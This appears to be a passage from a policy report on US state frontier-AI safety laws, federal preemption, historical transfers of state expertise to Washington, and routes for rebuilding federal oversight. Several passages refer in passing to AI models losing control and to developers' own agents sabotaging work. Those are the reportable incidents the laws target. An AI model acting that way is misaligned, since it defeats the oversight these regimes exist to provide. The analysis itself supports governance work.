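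The staff would be the hardest to get back, since reviewers who left for AI companies might never return. Some of DIGIT's work could move to ASSET, the Attorney General's AI unit, if it opted in to the federal reports. ASSET might learn more than DIGIT does now, since the July bill defines an incident more broadly than New York does. But ASSET is mainly lawyers who also handle chatbot cases, and the bill doesn't specify whether they could share the reports with DIGIT or the university centre.

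California would lose less of its organisation, because Cal OES existed long before SB 53 and has plenty of other work. Its voluntary scheme for approving auditors would probably survive, since it places no duty on developers. Illinois's audits would never begin if Congress passed a federal ceiling during 2027.

### The dispute over a patchwork

The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a November 2025 estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

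About $561 billion of the $600 billion in savings, or 94%, is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive, and the government would then collect more tax. If state laws slow adoption only slightly, most of the savings disappear. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and no independent estimate confirms it.

The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. A law on hiring software could make an employer hesitate to buy the software, but SB 53 places no obligations on that employer. Even if CCIA's total were right, it would be very weak evidence of what the country would gain from overriding frontier laws.

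Keith describes a 1 December panel at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave better examples. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said such differences are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. He added that companies need a consistent national approach and that preemption isn't a goal in itself.

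Republican supporters of federal legislation also connect the patchwork of state laws to competition with China. When the June draft appeared, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana warned that 50 state laws could make the country fall behind (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She wanted one national standard for developing models, with states still able to protect children.

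Fiefia replied at the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress something to build on. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, agreed that a federal law could bring consistency but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then deal with any real contradictions between federal and state law case by case.

The states currently have the stronger argument when it comes to frontier developers, because the three frontier laws are so similar. But the industry's case could get stronger. California may soon require testing by auditors the state assigns, while Illinois requires developers to choose their own. If Utah and several newly Democratic states also passed laws, a company could face overlapping audits of the same model. Congress could prevent that by making one good audit count in every state, a much smaller step than ending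 the states' power to require audits.

### What the new Congress could pass

The elections of November 2026 made a ceiling much less likely. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to the Republicans' 44. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then decide which version gets a vote in the new House, whose members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

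Voters have given them a reason to act. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. But Democrats haven't agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it because it would take issues away from their committees.

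A floor that passed the House could still fail in the Senate or be vetoed by Trump. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. For that, Democrats would need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

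Trump has reason to veto Trahan's new version of the bill. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and this version would let them continue while adding federal rules. He might accept a compromise that gave the industry more, such as one that barred states from setting stricter reporting deadlines than the federal ones but let them require stricter audits. Obernolte, the bill's original Republican sponsor, has so far refused to endorse the new version, which suggests that even he needs persuading.

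None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement, but Butler didn't expect the president to sign a bill in that time, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one. If they are right, DIGIT will have at least its first year of incident reports before Congress settles the question of preemption. The Justice Department could sue in the meantime, and a judge could suspend part of the RAISE Act during the case.

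## When has expertise built in the states moved to Washington before?

State expertise moved to Washington most completely in the 1930s, when officials who had run relief and labour programmes in New York and Wisconsin took federal jobs and built national versions of them. Less expertise moved in later cases. Congress copied the design of Massachusetts's 2006 health reform, but the people who ran it mostly stayed in Boston. Federal regulators adopted limits much like California's on greenhouse gases from cars, but California kept its engineers. California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, but Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive one by the end of 2025.

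In most cases, the states built something the federal government had never had. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether state capacity can move to Washington than about whether states can preserve what Washington has given up.

### Relief and social insurance, 1931 to 1935

In October 1931 Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York, created the Temporary Emergency Relief Administration, with $20 million to help the unemployed. Its board hired Harry Hopkins, a social worker who headed a New York health charity, to run it. Hopkins had to work out rules for a programme he considered the first of its kind in any state. Work projects had to be useful without replacing ordinary city jobs, and wages had to match the going rate. Because money was short, each household could have only one of these jobs.

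Soon after Roosevelt became president in March 1933, Hopkins suggested that the federal government copy the New York agency. Congress passed a relief act in May and Roosevelt put Hopkins in charge, according to June Hopkins, in *The New York State Temporary Emergency Relief Administration*. She is Harry Hopkins's granddaughter and may overstate his influence, but Living New Deal's *Federal Emergency Relief Act (1933)* confirms his appointment and dates the new agency to 12 May. The programme and its director had moved from state to federal government in about nineteen months.

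New York had good reason to hand relief work over to Washington. Its relief was inadequate, which Hopkins blamed on a lack of money, and the states were beginning to ask Washington to pay. New York has less reason to hand over the work of DIGIT, its AI office, because developers will cover the office's costs.

Unemployment insurance took longer. It pays laid-off workers from a fund financed mainly by employers' contributions. A Massachusetts legislator introduced the first state bill in 1916, and a Wisconsin bill came within one vote of passing in 1921. In 1933 alone, legislators in 24 states introduced 65 bills, but Wisconsin's law, passed in early 1932, was still the only one. According to Witte's *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act*, the main reason was that every state feared its employers would lose business to competitors in states without such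 a law.

Senator Robert Wagner and Representative David Lewis proposed a solution in February 1934. Their bill would have taxed most employers of ten or more people at 5% of payroll, but let them subtract what they paid into a state unemployment fund. States would no longer have been able to save their employers money by not setting up a fund. An employer with a payroll of $100,000 who paid $5,000 into his state's fund would have owed no federal tax. If his state had no fund, he would have paid the same $5,000 to Washington and his workers would have gotten no insurance.

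The bill died that session, and in June 1934 Roosevelt set up a Committee on Economic Security to design a broader programme. Its chair, Frances Perkins, had been New York's industrial commissioner before Roosevelt made her Secretary of Labor. She relied heavily on Arthur Altmeyer, who had been secretary of Wisconsin's labour regulator, the Industrial Commission, since 1922, according to the Social Security Administration's *Papers of Arthur J. Altmeyer*.

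Perkins knew of Altmeyer partly because he often came to Washington to ask for federal help for Wisconsin. DeWitt (1997) recounts in *Never A Finished Thing* that she asked him in early 1933 to help reorganise her department temporarily. He took leave from his state job and stayed on to enforce federal labour codes. When he returned home, he found a telegram from Perkins, took the next train back and accepted a permanent post as assistant secretary.

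The leave of absence let Altmeyer try Washington without giving up his job in Wisconsin, and it let Perkins see how well he worked before she offered him a permanent job.

Altmeyer wrote the presidential message that promised a programme of economic security, and chaired the committee's technical board. He chose Edwin Witte, his former boss in Wisconsin, as the committee's executive director. Witte had been acting head of the division that ran Wisconsin's new unemployment law earlier that year. The committee also recruited the director of Minnesota's employment service, and a former chairman of Ohio's unemployment insurance commission advised on the plan. Altmeyer ran Social Security from 1937 to 1953, so the federal government drew on his experience for nearly twenty years.

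Wisconsin's law didn't become the national law, however. It gave each employer a separate account, whereas other plans pooled everyone's contributions. Most of the committee's experts first wanted a single federal system but couldn't agree on the details. They concluded that the country had too little experience to choose one design, so states should experiment. The House then rewrote the bill to accept only pooled funds, which would have ruled out Wisconsin's approach, but the Senate reversed the change.

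The Social Security Act of August 1935 kept the tax offset and let each state choose its own plan. By early 1936, eight more states and the District of Columbia had unemployment insurance laws. Witte was defending his own work while the tax still faced a court challenge, so he had reason to stress how much freedom the states had. But the rapid spread of state laws supports his claim that fear of competition had been holding states back.

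### Massachusetts's health reform, 2006 to 2010

In April 2006 Massachusetts passed a law that required most adults to have health insurance, subsidised it for people on low incomes and created a marketplace, the Connector, where people could compare plans. The federal Affordable Care Act of March 2010 had the same three elements. Congress also had four years of evidence that coverage had risen and the state's insurance market had kept working.

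Some people involved in the state plan also worked on the federal one, but they were mostly advisers. Jonathan Gruber, an economist who had modelled the cost of the state plan and sat on the Connector's board, did similar modelling for the Obama administration. John McDonough had led a Boston advocacy group that campaigned for the state law. He worked on the federal bill for the Senate health committee, chaired by Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts. Jon Kingsdale, the Connector's first executive director, was still running it when Congress passed the act.

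HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace's website, barely worked when it launched in October 2013. Experienced administrators might have helped, but Massachusetts's own website also failed that autumn, after the state rebuilt it to meet the federal requirements. The Connector, the state's marketplace, had seven years' experience, yet it struggled with a new system that had to do different things.

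The federal government could copy SB 53 in much the same way, by writing similar reporting duties into a statute without hiring anyone from Cal OES. It would get the legal authority quickly, but its staff would have to learn for themselves which reports deserved attention.

### California's car standards

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government started developing a national programme. By 1967 several other states were preparing their own standards, and carmakers wanted a single national one. A federal health official had already sympathised with them at a Senate hearing, saying "You would go out of your mind" about a company that had to design for varying state rules.

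Congress responded by barring states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* explains that federal officials had to waive the ban for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, if the state met certain conditions. Only California qualified. Supporters of the waiver wanted the state to act as a laboratory whose results the whole country could use.

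The waiver gave California a lasting reason to employ experts. Federal officials must refuse a waiver if California's standards aren't feasible, which depends on whether the technology exists, how long companies have to adopt it and what it costs. Without good engineers, California would find it hard to defend its standards on those points.

Before 1977, each California pollution standard had to protect people at least as well as its federal equivalent. Congress changed the test that year so that the standards only have to do so taken together, which lets California accept a weaker limit on one pollutant to get a stricter one on another. If Representative Lori Trahan makes the FRONTIER Act a minimum that states can exceed, she will also have to choose whether to compare state and federal rules one by one or together.

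In 1977, Congress also let other states adopt California's standards, provided they did so without changes. Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, even if dozens of states wanted stricter ones.

California has still depended on federal officials to approve its waivers. They have granted most of its requests, but sometimes very slowly. California asked for a waiver for its rules on vehicles' diagnostic systems in August 1990 and didn't get it until October 1996, well after the rules had taken effect.

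The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), rather than California, usually led on heavy diesel vehicles. It adds that sharing leadership helped the two governments exchange expertise. They could do this because both had specialists, which isn't yet true of frontier AI.

Greenhouse gases became the main dispute in the 2000s. In 2002 California passed a law to limit them, and its Air Resources Board adopted standards two years later. President George W. Bush's administration refused California a waiver, although more than a dozen states had adopted the standards or planned to. In May 2009 President Barack Obama announced a deal with carmakers and California. The next year federal agencies issued national standards that were due to reach roughly California's level by 2016, and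 California agreed to accept cars that met them.

California's limits took about eight years to become the basis of a national standard. The Air Resources Board kept its staff, who then worked with federal agencies on the next round of rules. When the first Trump administration withdrew California's waiver in 2019 and weakened the national standards in 2020, the state still had experts and working relations with the industry, which helped it reach agreements with Ford, Honda and several other carmakers to keep cutting emissions.

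Some of that capacity returned to Washington after Joe Biden became president, which makes this the closest of these cases to a state refuge. In 2021 his administration appointed Steven Cliff, a senior official at the Air Resources Board, to the federal agency that sets fuel economy standards. He later led the agency, then returned to California in 2022 to run the board's staff. Meanwhile, federal regulators tightened the national standards and restored the waiver.

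The federal government changed course again under Trump. *Climate Policy Havens* (Farber 2025) describes how states prepared after the November 2024 election to protect their climate policies. California Governor Gavin Newsom called a special legislative session. But in June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling waivers for some of California's newest vehicle rules, and the state sued.

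California then issued emergency rules to fill the gap. That November the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, complained that the rules provided "neither clarity nor certainty" and asked for confirmation that the state wouldn't take action against companies that followed them. California can still seek waivers for other rules, because the general waiver clause remains in the U.S. Code's *State standards*, but more than fifty years of special legal status didn't protect it from a hostile Congress.

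### Consumer privacy since 2018

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to see the personal data companies hold about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted. In 2020 the state's voters approved a separate agency to write and enforce privacy rules. About twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by the end of 2025.

Congress came close to passing a federal data privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bipartisan bill 53 to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would displace her state's stronger protections, and the full House never voted on it. Another attempt failed in 2024. Legislators disagreed above all about whether federal law should override state laws and whether people should be able to sue companies themselves.

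At least one prominent expert went the other way, from federal to state government. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, became the first head of California's privacy agency in 2021.

California's success may have made a federal law harder to pass. Once the state had strong rules and an agency to apply them, its representatives, who form the largest delegation in the House, had a reason to oppose a federal ceiling on state rules. The frontier AI laws could have the same effect. New York's members of Congress now have more reason to oppose a ceiling because it would take away most of DIGIT's work.

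### Do companies bring state rules to Washington?

Companies that dislike regulation sometimes ask Congress to regulate them. In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian proposed an explanation that later writers called defensive preemption theory. If states pass inconsistent and increasingly strict laws, an industry may decide that one federal law would be cheaper to follow and lobby for one that bars states from setting stricter rules.

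Suppose meeting a fairly strict national standard would cost a carmaker $60 million. If only one state had its own standard, meeting it might cost an extra $20 million, so the company would prefer no federal rule. If five states each adopted a different standard, the cost might rise to $100 million, and the company would be better off with the national one.

DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, applied the theory to climate policy. They argued that state laws can also make supporters of regulation turn to Congress, because those laws don't achieve enough by themselves. Congress then hears from both sides at once, which makes a federal law more likely.

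The theory fits the car standards best. Carmakers sought a national rule in 1967 when several states were about to follow California, and they accepted one in 2009 when more than a dozen states wanted California's greenhouse gas limits. The 2009 example is less clear because General Motors and Chrysler needed federal money to survive and could not easily refuse the rule.

Conflicting state requirements don't explain the federal unemployment insurance law, because only Wisconsin had a law of its own. Other states held back because they feared a race to the bottom, in which states compete for business by keeping their rules weak, and a federal law removed that fear. Johnston (2014) describes a more selfish motive in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, arguing that older industrial states supported federal pollution standards because these imposed costs on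 less developed competitors. Wisconsin had a similar interest in seeing employers elsewhere pay for unemployment insurance.

Massachusetts doesn't fit either. It was the only state that required most adults to have insurance, so insurers had no conflicting state mandates to escape. Congress acted mainly because Democrats had wanted to expand coverage for decades and briefly had the votes.

Many large technology firms asked for a single federal privacy law that would override state laws, as the theory predicts, but Congress didn't pass one. The theory explains what companies want from Congress better than it explains whether Congress will agree. DeShazo and Freeman had the same problem with climate policy, their own subject. They expected that federal climate legislation would soon include a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The House passed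 such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

AI companies' calls for a federal law are therefore weak evidence that one is coming. Even if the companies got one, the states' expertise might not move to Washington with the rules, because a company that wants a single reporting deadline gains nothing when the federal government hires the state officials who used to read its reports.

### What separates the cases

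| Case | Who moved | What else moved | What stayed in the state | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York relief | Hopkins and Perkins | The model for a national agency | The state agency | 19 months |
| Wisconsin unemployment insurance | Altmeyer and Witte | Administrative experience | The law and the office that ran it | About three and a half years |
| Massachusetts health reform | A few advisers | Policy design and evidence | The Connector and most of its staff | Four years |
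| California greenhouse gas standards | One senior official, in 2021 | Limits and technical research | The Air Resources Board | About eight years |
| Consumer privacy | Nobody prominent | No comprehensive law | The law and the privacy agency | Nothing by the end of 2025 |

Personal connections explain much of the difference. Roosevelt had seen Hopkins and Perkins at work in New York, and Altmeyer chose a man he had worked for. A president or cabinet secretary who came from state government would know whom to call. Someone who had never dealt with DIGIT might not think to look there.

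The New Deal also created federal agencies with senior posts to fill. In 2010 EPA already had its own vehicle engineers, so it needed California's research more than the state's staff. CAISI is small enough that new funding could create many openings, and state officials who understood incident reports might then be useful there.

Federal laws passed more easily when they left the states a role. States ran unemployment insurance after 1935 and could run their own health insurance marketplaces after 2010. The privacy bills would have replaced state rules, and California opposed them. A federal AI law might meet less resistance if it let DIGIT keep receiving reports or gave states with strong rules a waiver like California's.

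Moving all of a state's experts to Washington would also be risky. If California's vehicle engineers had all joined EPA in 2010, the state would have had little expertise of its own when the federal government weakened the standards ten years later. Temporary postings like Altmeyer's first one let a state lend its experts without losing them permanently.

Five cases are too few to show how often state expertise moves to Washington. They are well known partly because four of them ended in national policy, while many other state programmes never did. A fair test would start with every state programme that could have moved and count how many did. The relief and insurance cases share a president and a Secretary of Labor, so they aren't really independent examples of how people move. Only the car standards involve both a federal retreat and a later return, the sequence a refuge for AI policy would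 need.

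## By what routes could AI safety capacity return to the federal government?

AI safety capacity could return to the federal government in five ways. Congress could copy the state laws, voters could elect the people who wrote them to federal office, federal agencies could hire or borrow state staff, state offices could pass on the reports they receive, or a federal regulator could share enforcement with the states. Copying state laws has gone furthest. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, reuses much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though Congress hasn't passed it. There is little sign that staff or confidential reports have started to move to the federal government.

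### Copying state rules into a federal law

A federal statute could restore legal authority, which can't move with people or files. Congress could build on state law, because the states have already settled most of the definitions and companies have begun to follow them. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and, like them, counts later fine-tuning. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, and lists the same three kinds of dangerous behaviour in the same order. Both the bill and Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 make an exception for information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form".

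The table shows where the sponsors kept the states' rules and where they changed them.

| Subject | State law | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that isn't publicly available, with cyber weapons added |
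| Stolen or altered model weights | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on a schedule the regulator accepts (New York) | The same |
| Registration | Contacts, addresses and main owners (New York) | Nearly the same |
| Compliance audit | Yearly, by an outside auditor (Illinois) | Nearly the same |
| Verification organizations | Voluntary (California) | Mandatory for the very largest developers |

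The definition of a large developer changes most. A start-up that spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would escape the heaviest duties in all three states but not the federal ones. A software company that earns $2 billion a year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years would face the heaviest state duties but not the federal ones. The federal test is better at covering companies that spend heavily before they have many customers, which the first version of the RAISE Act also tried to do.

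The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack, because it makes any loss of control reportable. But the sponsors didn't define "loss of control", which matters more once the injury requirement is gone. A federal office might have received a report on each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. Copying a state's definition would not provide one.

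The sponsors' proposal went furthest beyond state law on verification. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records, judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and report to the government at least every six months. An Illinois auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own framework and the transparency rules.

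The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes this provision as unique. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. California officials proposed a similar power for the state four months later. The bill has no whistleblower protections, although its drafters could have taken the text from California or Illinois.

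Three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored the bill by September, according to U.S. House records, but it was still in committee. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Support from one of the main companies the rules would bind makes a federal law easier to pass.

The main obstacle is disagreement over whether stricter state rules should survive. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. His co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state rules would stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Those additions would bring the bill closer to California's November proposals, so federal copying of state policy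 may continue even while the sponsors disagree.

### Electing the people who wrote the state laws

Scott Wiener, who wrote the frontier AI bill SB 53 and steered it through the California legislature, will enter Congress in January. He will bring his knowledge of which clauses the companies fought over and what they accepted. He won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November, as the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* reports.

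According to the French news site Entrevue, Wiener wants a federal regulator with real powers, whistleblower protections, mandatory testing and audits, and an emergency stop for AI systems. The July bill already includes a regulator, audits and emergency orders, so his most obvious addition would be the whistleblower protections. But he opposes broad preemption that would stop California and other states from legislating, so his position is closer to Trahan's planned version than to the one she introduced with Obernolte.

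Wiener will be a new member in a House of 435. He hopes to join a special committee on AI, but House leaders haven't decided whether to create one. Without it, he would need to sit on one of the committees that handle the bill or influence one of their members. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may be easier to join. Its members plan to help write bills and, when AI systems malfunction, to quickly ask their contacts in industry and government what went wrong.

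Entrevue reports that Wiener's campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Wiener denies that this makes him too close to the industry, and says the group supported him because he was the first elected official to introduce and pass such rules. He introduced SB 1047 in 2024, which supports his claim about the timing. Still, a colleague who disliked a clause that Anthropic wanted could easily use the funding to attack it.

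Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, tried to make the same move but lost the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher had cosponsored the act, so the Democratic nominee would have been a supporter of the law whichever of the two won. But a cosponsor usually knows less about the negotiations than the sponsor who conducted them.

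These two elections show why states can't rely on this route. Voters choose a representative for many reasons besides frontier AI, and Wiener is also known for his work on housing and transgender rights. Even a state legislator who wins takes only his own experience to Washington, while the people who read incident reports remain in state government.

### Borrowing and rehiring staff

The simplest way to borrow those people is an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment. The 1970 act lets a federal agency temporarily take someone from a state or local government, a university or an approved non-profit, and lets federal employees work temporarily at those organizations. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

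The borrowed employee either stays on the home employer's payroll or takes leave and accepts a temporary federal appointment. The two employers negotiate who pays, and the federal agency can cover all, part or none of the cost. Suppose DIGIT lent CAISI a reviewer who earned $150,000 a year. If CAISI reimbursed her whole salary, New York could pay a temporary replacement. If the two split it evenly, New York would pay $75,000 a year for work that mainly helped the federal government, and would hope she returned better trained.

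Not everyone can go. Under the rules of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, candidates from outside the federal government must have worked for their home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. Elected officials are ineligible, and so are state employees in temporary, term or other non-career posts. That could be a problem for the states' best-known experts:

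- DIGIT advertised a management post whose holder the state can dismiss at any time, so a federal agency might decide that it isn't a career position.
- Michael Chen, who advises Cal OES, works for a non-profit. A federal agency could approve the non-profit for assignments, but it would also have to decide whether Chen's job there was permanent enough.
- Professors with permanent posts usually qualify, so the researchers at New York's new testing centre may be the easiest to borrow.

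A federal agency could also use the act to protect its own experts. A federal employee who goes on assignment must agree to return to federal service for at least as long as the assignment lasted. CAISI could have lent two evaluators to California in 2026 and gotten them back in 2028 with experience of SB 53's incident reports. This would have been the most orderly kind of refuge, but it requires the agency's consent, and an administration that objects to state AI laws has little reason to help apply them.

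Former permanent federal employees in the ordinary civil service can ask for reinstatement, which lets an agency rehire them without making them compete against the general public but doesn't guarantee them a job. Eligibility has no time limit for people who completed the three years of service needed for full career status or who have veterans' preference. For other former permanent employees, it normally ends three years after they leave.

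That limit matters for the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced only in November 2023. A specialist who joined the civil service to work there and left in February 2025 had at most about fifteen months of service. If she held a permanent post and has no veterans' preference, she will lose her eligibility in February 2028, almost a year before the next president takes office. Specialists on fixed-term contracts were never eligible. Agencies also give some priority to people they laid off, but only for a limited period.

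Federal agencies can use term appointments to hire for a particular project. These last more than a year and usually no more than four, which would suit someone setting up a national system for incident reports. The agency doesn't have to promise a permanent job, and a state official might be able to take leave instead of resigning. But a term appointment gives the employee no right to stay after it ends and no reinstatement rights, so the federal government could lose her again just as the system started working.

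No staff assignment between CAISI and a state frontier office is publicly known. The law allows such assignments, and Arthur Altmeyer's temporary posting from Wisconsin in 1933 showed how well they can work. The main obstacle is that a federal official has to want the person. Collin Burns reportedly lost CAISI's top job because he had worked for Anthropic, and a former regulator from California or New York might face similar suspicion. The states would hesitate too, since an office as new as DIGIT can't easily spare anyone.

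### Passing on the reports

State offices will soon hold records that no federal agency has. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This requirement gives a cautious official a reason to redact a report or hold it back.

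Davis Polk notes that New York can also share internal-use summaries, which California's SB 53 doesn't expressly allow. New York is therefore the more useful source for a federal office that wants to know how developers have used their own models.

To estimate how many summaries New York might have by January 2029, assume that six large developers register and each files one summary a quarter, starting with January to March 2027. Summaries are due 30 days after each quarter ends.

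| Date | Quarters filed | Summaries held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 April 2027 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 January 2028 | 4 | 24 |
| 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office | 7 | 42 |
| 30 January 2029 | 8 | 48 |

New York would also have 12 disclosure statements if each company had renewed its registration once. Nobody can predict the number of incident reports.

Two or three people could read forty-eight summaries in a few weeks. Together, the summaries could show, for example, that a developer had called sabotage by its own agents unlikely for five quarters and then stopped saying so. A federal office that started collecting in 2029 couldn't see a similar pattern until 2031. But the companies write the summaries and New York doesn't test the models, so federal officials would more often use the summaries to decide what to ask than to settle a question.

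Confidentiality could become harder to guarantee after a transfer. The state laws exempt these documents from state public records requests, but a federal agency is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. That act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover much of the material. The July bill expressly exempts verifiers' reports but not incident reports. Congress could reassure developers by exempting incident reports too, at least while an incident is ongoing.

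Both states can also hand incident reporting over to the federal government without repealing any law. In California, Cal OES can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. Once a developer tells Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard, compliance with that standard counts as compliance with SB 53, and any violation of it also breaks California law.

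A state's recognition of a federal reporting rule can be undone. Suppose that in 2028 Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, Cal OES recognised the rule, and a later Congress weakened it in 2031. Cal OES would have to withdraw its recognition, and developers would owe reports to California again. The states would keep their legal authority after the federal reversal without passing new legislation.

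The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send California copies of their reports, so Cal OES might receive none for three years, and its staff might forget how to judge them. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers that follow a federal standard to still send it a copy of each report. California could easily add the same requirement.

For now there is no federal standard to recognise, and the White House accord of September didn't create one. A state office that wanted to share its files would also need a federal counterpart that could receive, protect and use them. CAISI is the obvious candidate, if it gets a permanent director.

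### Sharing enforcement with the states

Much less would have to move if the states kept enforcing under a federal floor. DIGIT could keep registering developers and reading their reports, while a federal office tested models and handled classified information. A state without a frontier law could rely on the federal one. Trahan's floor would work roughly this way.

The July bill already gives state attorneys general a larger part in enforcement than receiving incident reports. Those who opt in would also receive the verifiers' reports on the very largest developers, and verifiers could refer violations to them. An attorney general who thought a company had blacked out too much of the public version could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department would have 30 days to decide.

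Letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law could preserve enforcement even when a president opposed it. If a developer failed to report a loss of control and the Justice Department did nothing, a state attorney general who had opted in could sue for up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A president couldn't end the reporting duty by executive order and would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or find a way to keep the states out of court.

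Because the bill puts state suits on hold during a federal suit, a Justice Department friendly to the defendant could delay them by filing a weak case and letting it run slowly. Congress could limit this by letting a state resume its suit if the federal case made no progress within, say, six months. It could also write the opt-in procedures into the statute.

Industry also objects that a company might have to explain the same incident to the Commerce Department, DIGIT, Cal OES and several attorneys general. A single form sent to every regulator at once would partly address this objection, but several offices could still ask the company different questions or sue it.

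Shared enforcement also restores only some federal capacity. Attorneys general can punish a developer for hiding an incident, but they can't find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The federal government would still have to hire its own scientists and persuade developers to let them test models.

### Where the capacity would land

Obernolte and Trahan have proposed putting federal oversight in two different places. Their June draft would have made CAISI the regulator. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of the transparency rules and of licensing verifiers. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Trahan's office, lists the funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029.

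If half of that went on staff who cost $250,000 a year each, CAISI could employ 200 people. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law each year, and it often provides less than it has authorised.

In July the bill's sponsors proposed giving the powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead. The bill doesn't mention CAISI and authorises no budget. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. Within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers and criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, and open a confidential incident-reporting system.

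This is a lot of work for an office that doesn't exist yet. State officials could help most with it, because DIGIT has just built a registration portal and California must soon write criteria for verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly while the federal regime took years to build, leaving a period when neither worked. A few borrowed staff could shorten that period, but the office would still need a budget.

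CAISI could reasonably be kept separate from the regulator, because developers voluntarily let it test their models and might share less with an office that could fine them. The drawback is that the people who understand the models would work in a different part of the department from those who enforce the rules. The bill could reduce this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to consult CAISI and by protecting the information developers share for testing.

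Other House bills would give CAISI a firmer legal basis without making it a regulator. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish an AI centre in statute, and the *American Leadership in AI Act* has a section on CAISI. A statute would stop a president from abolishing the office by order, although the president could still leave posts empty. Funding is less certain. When the House Science Committee considered a related bill, H.R. 9363, Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the centre's authorisation to $100 million, then withdrew it.

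### A return in 2027 or in 2029?

Congress could pass a law in 2027, or a new president could rebuild federal oversight after taking office in January 2029. The table assumes that a law took effect on 1 July 2027 and that the six developers in the earlier example kept filing in New York.

| | Law in July 2027 | New administration in January 2029 |
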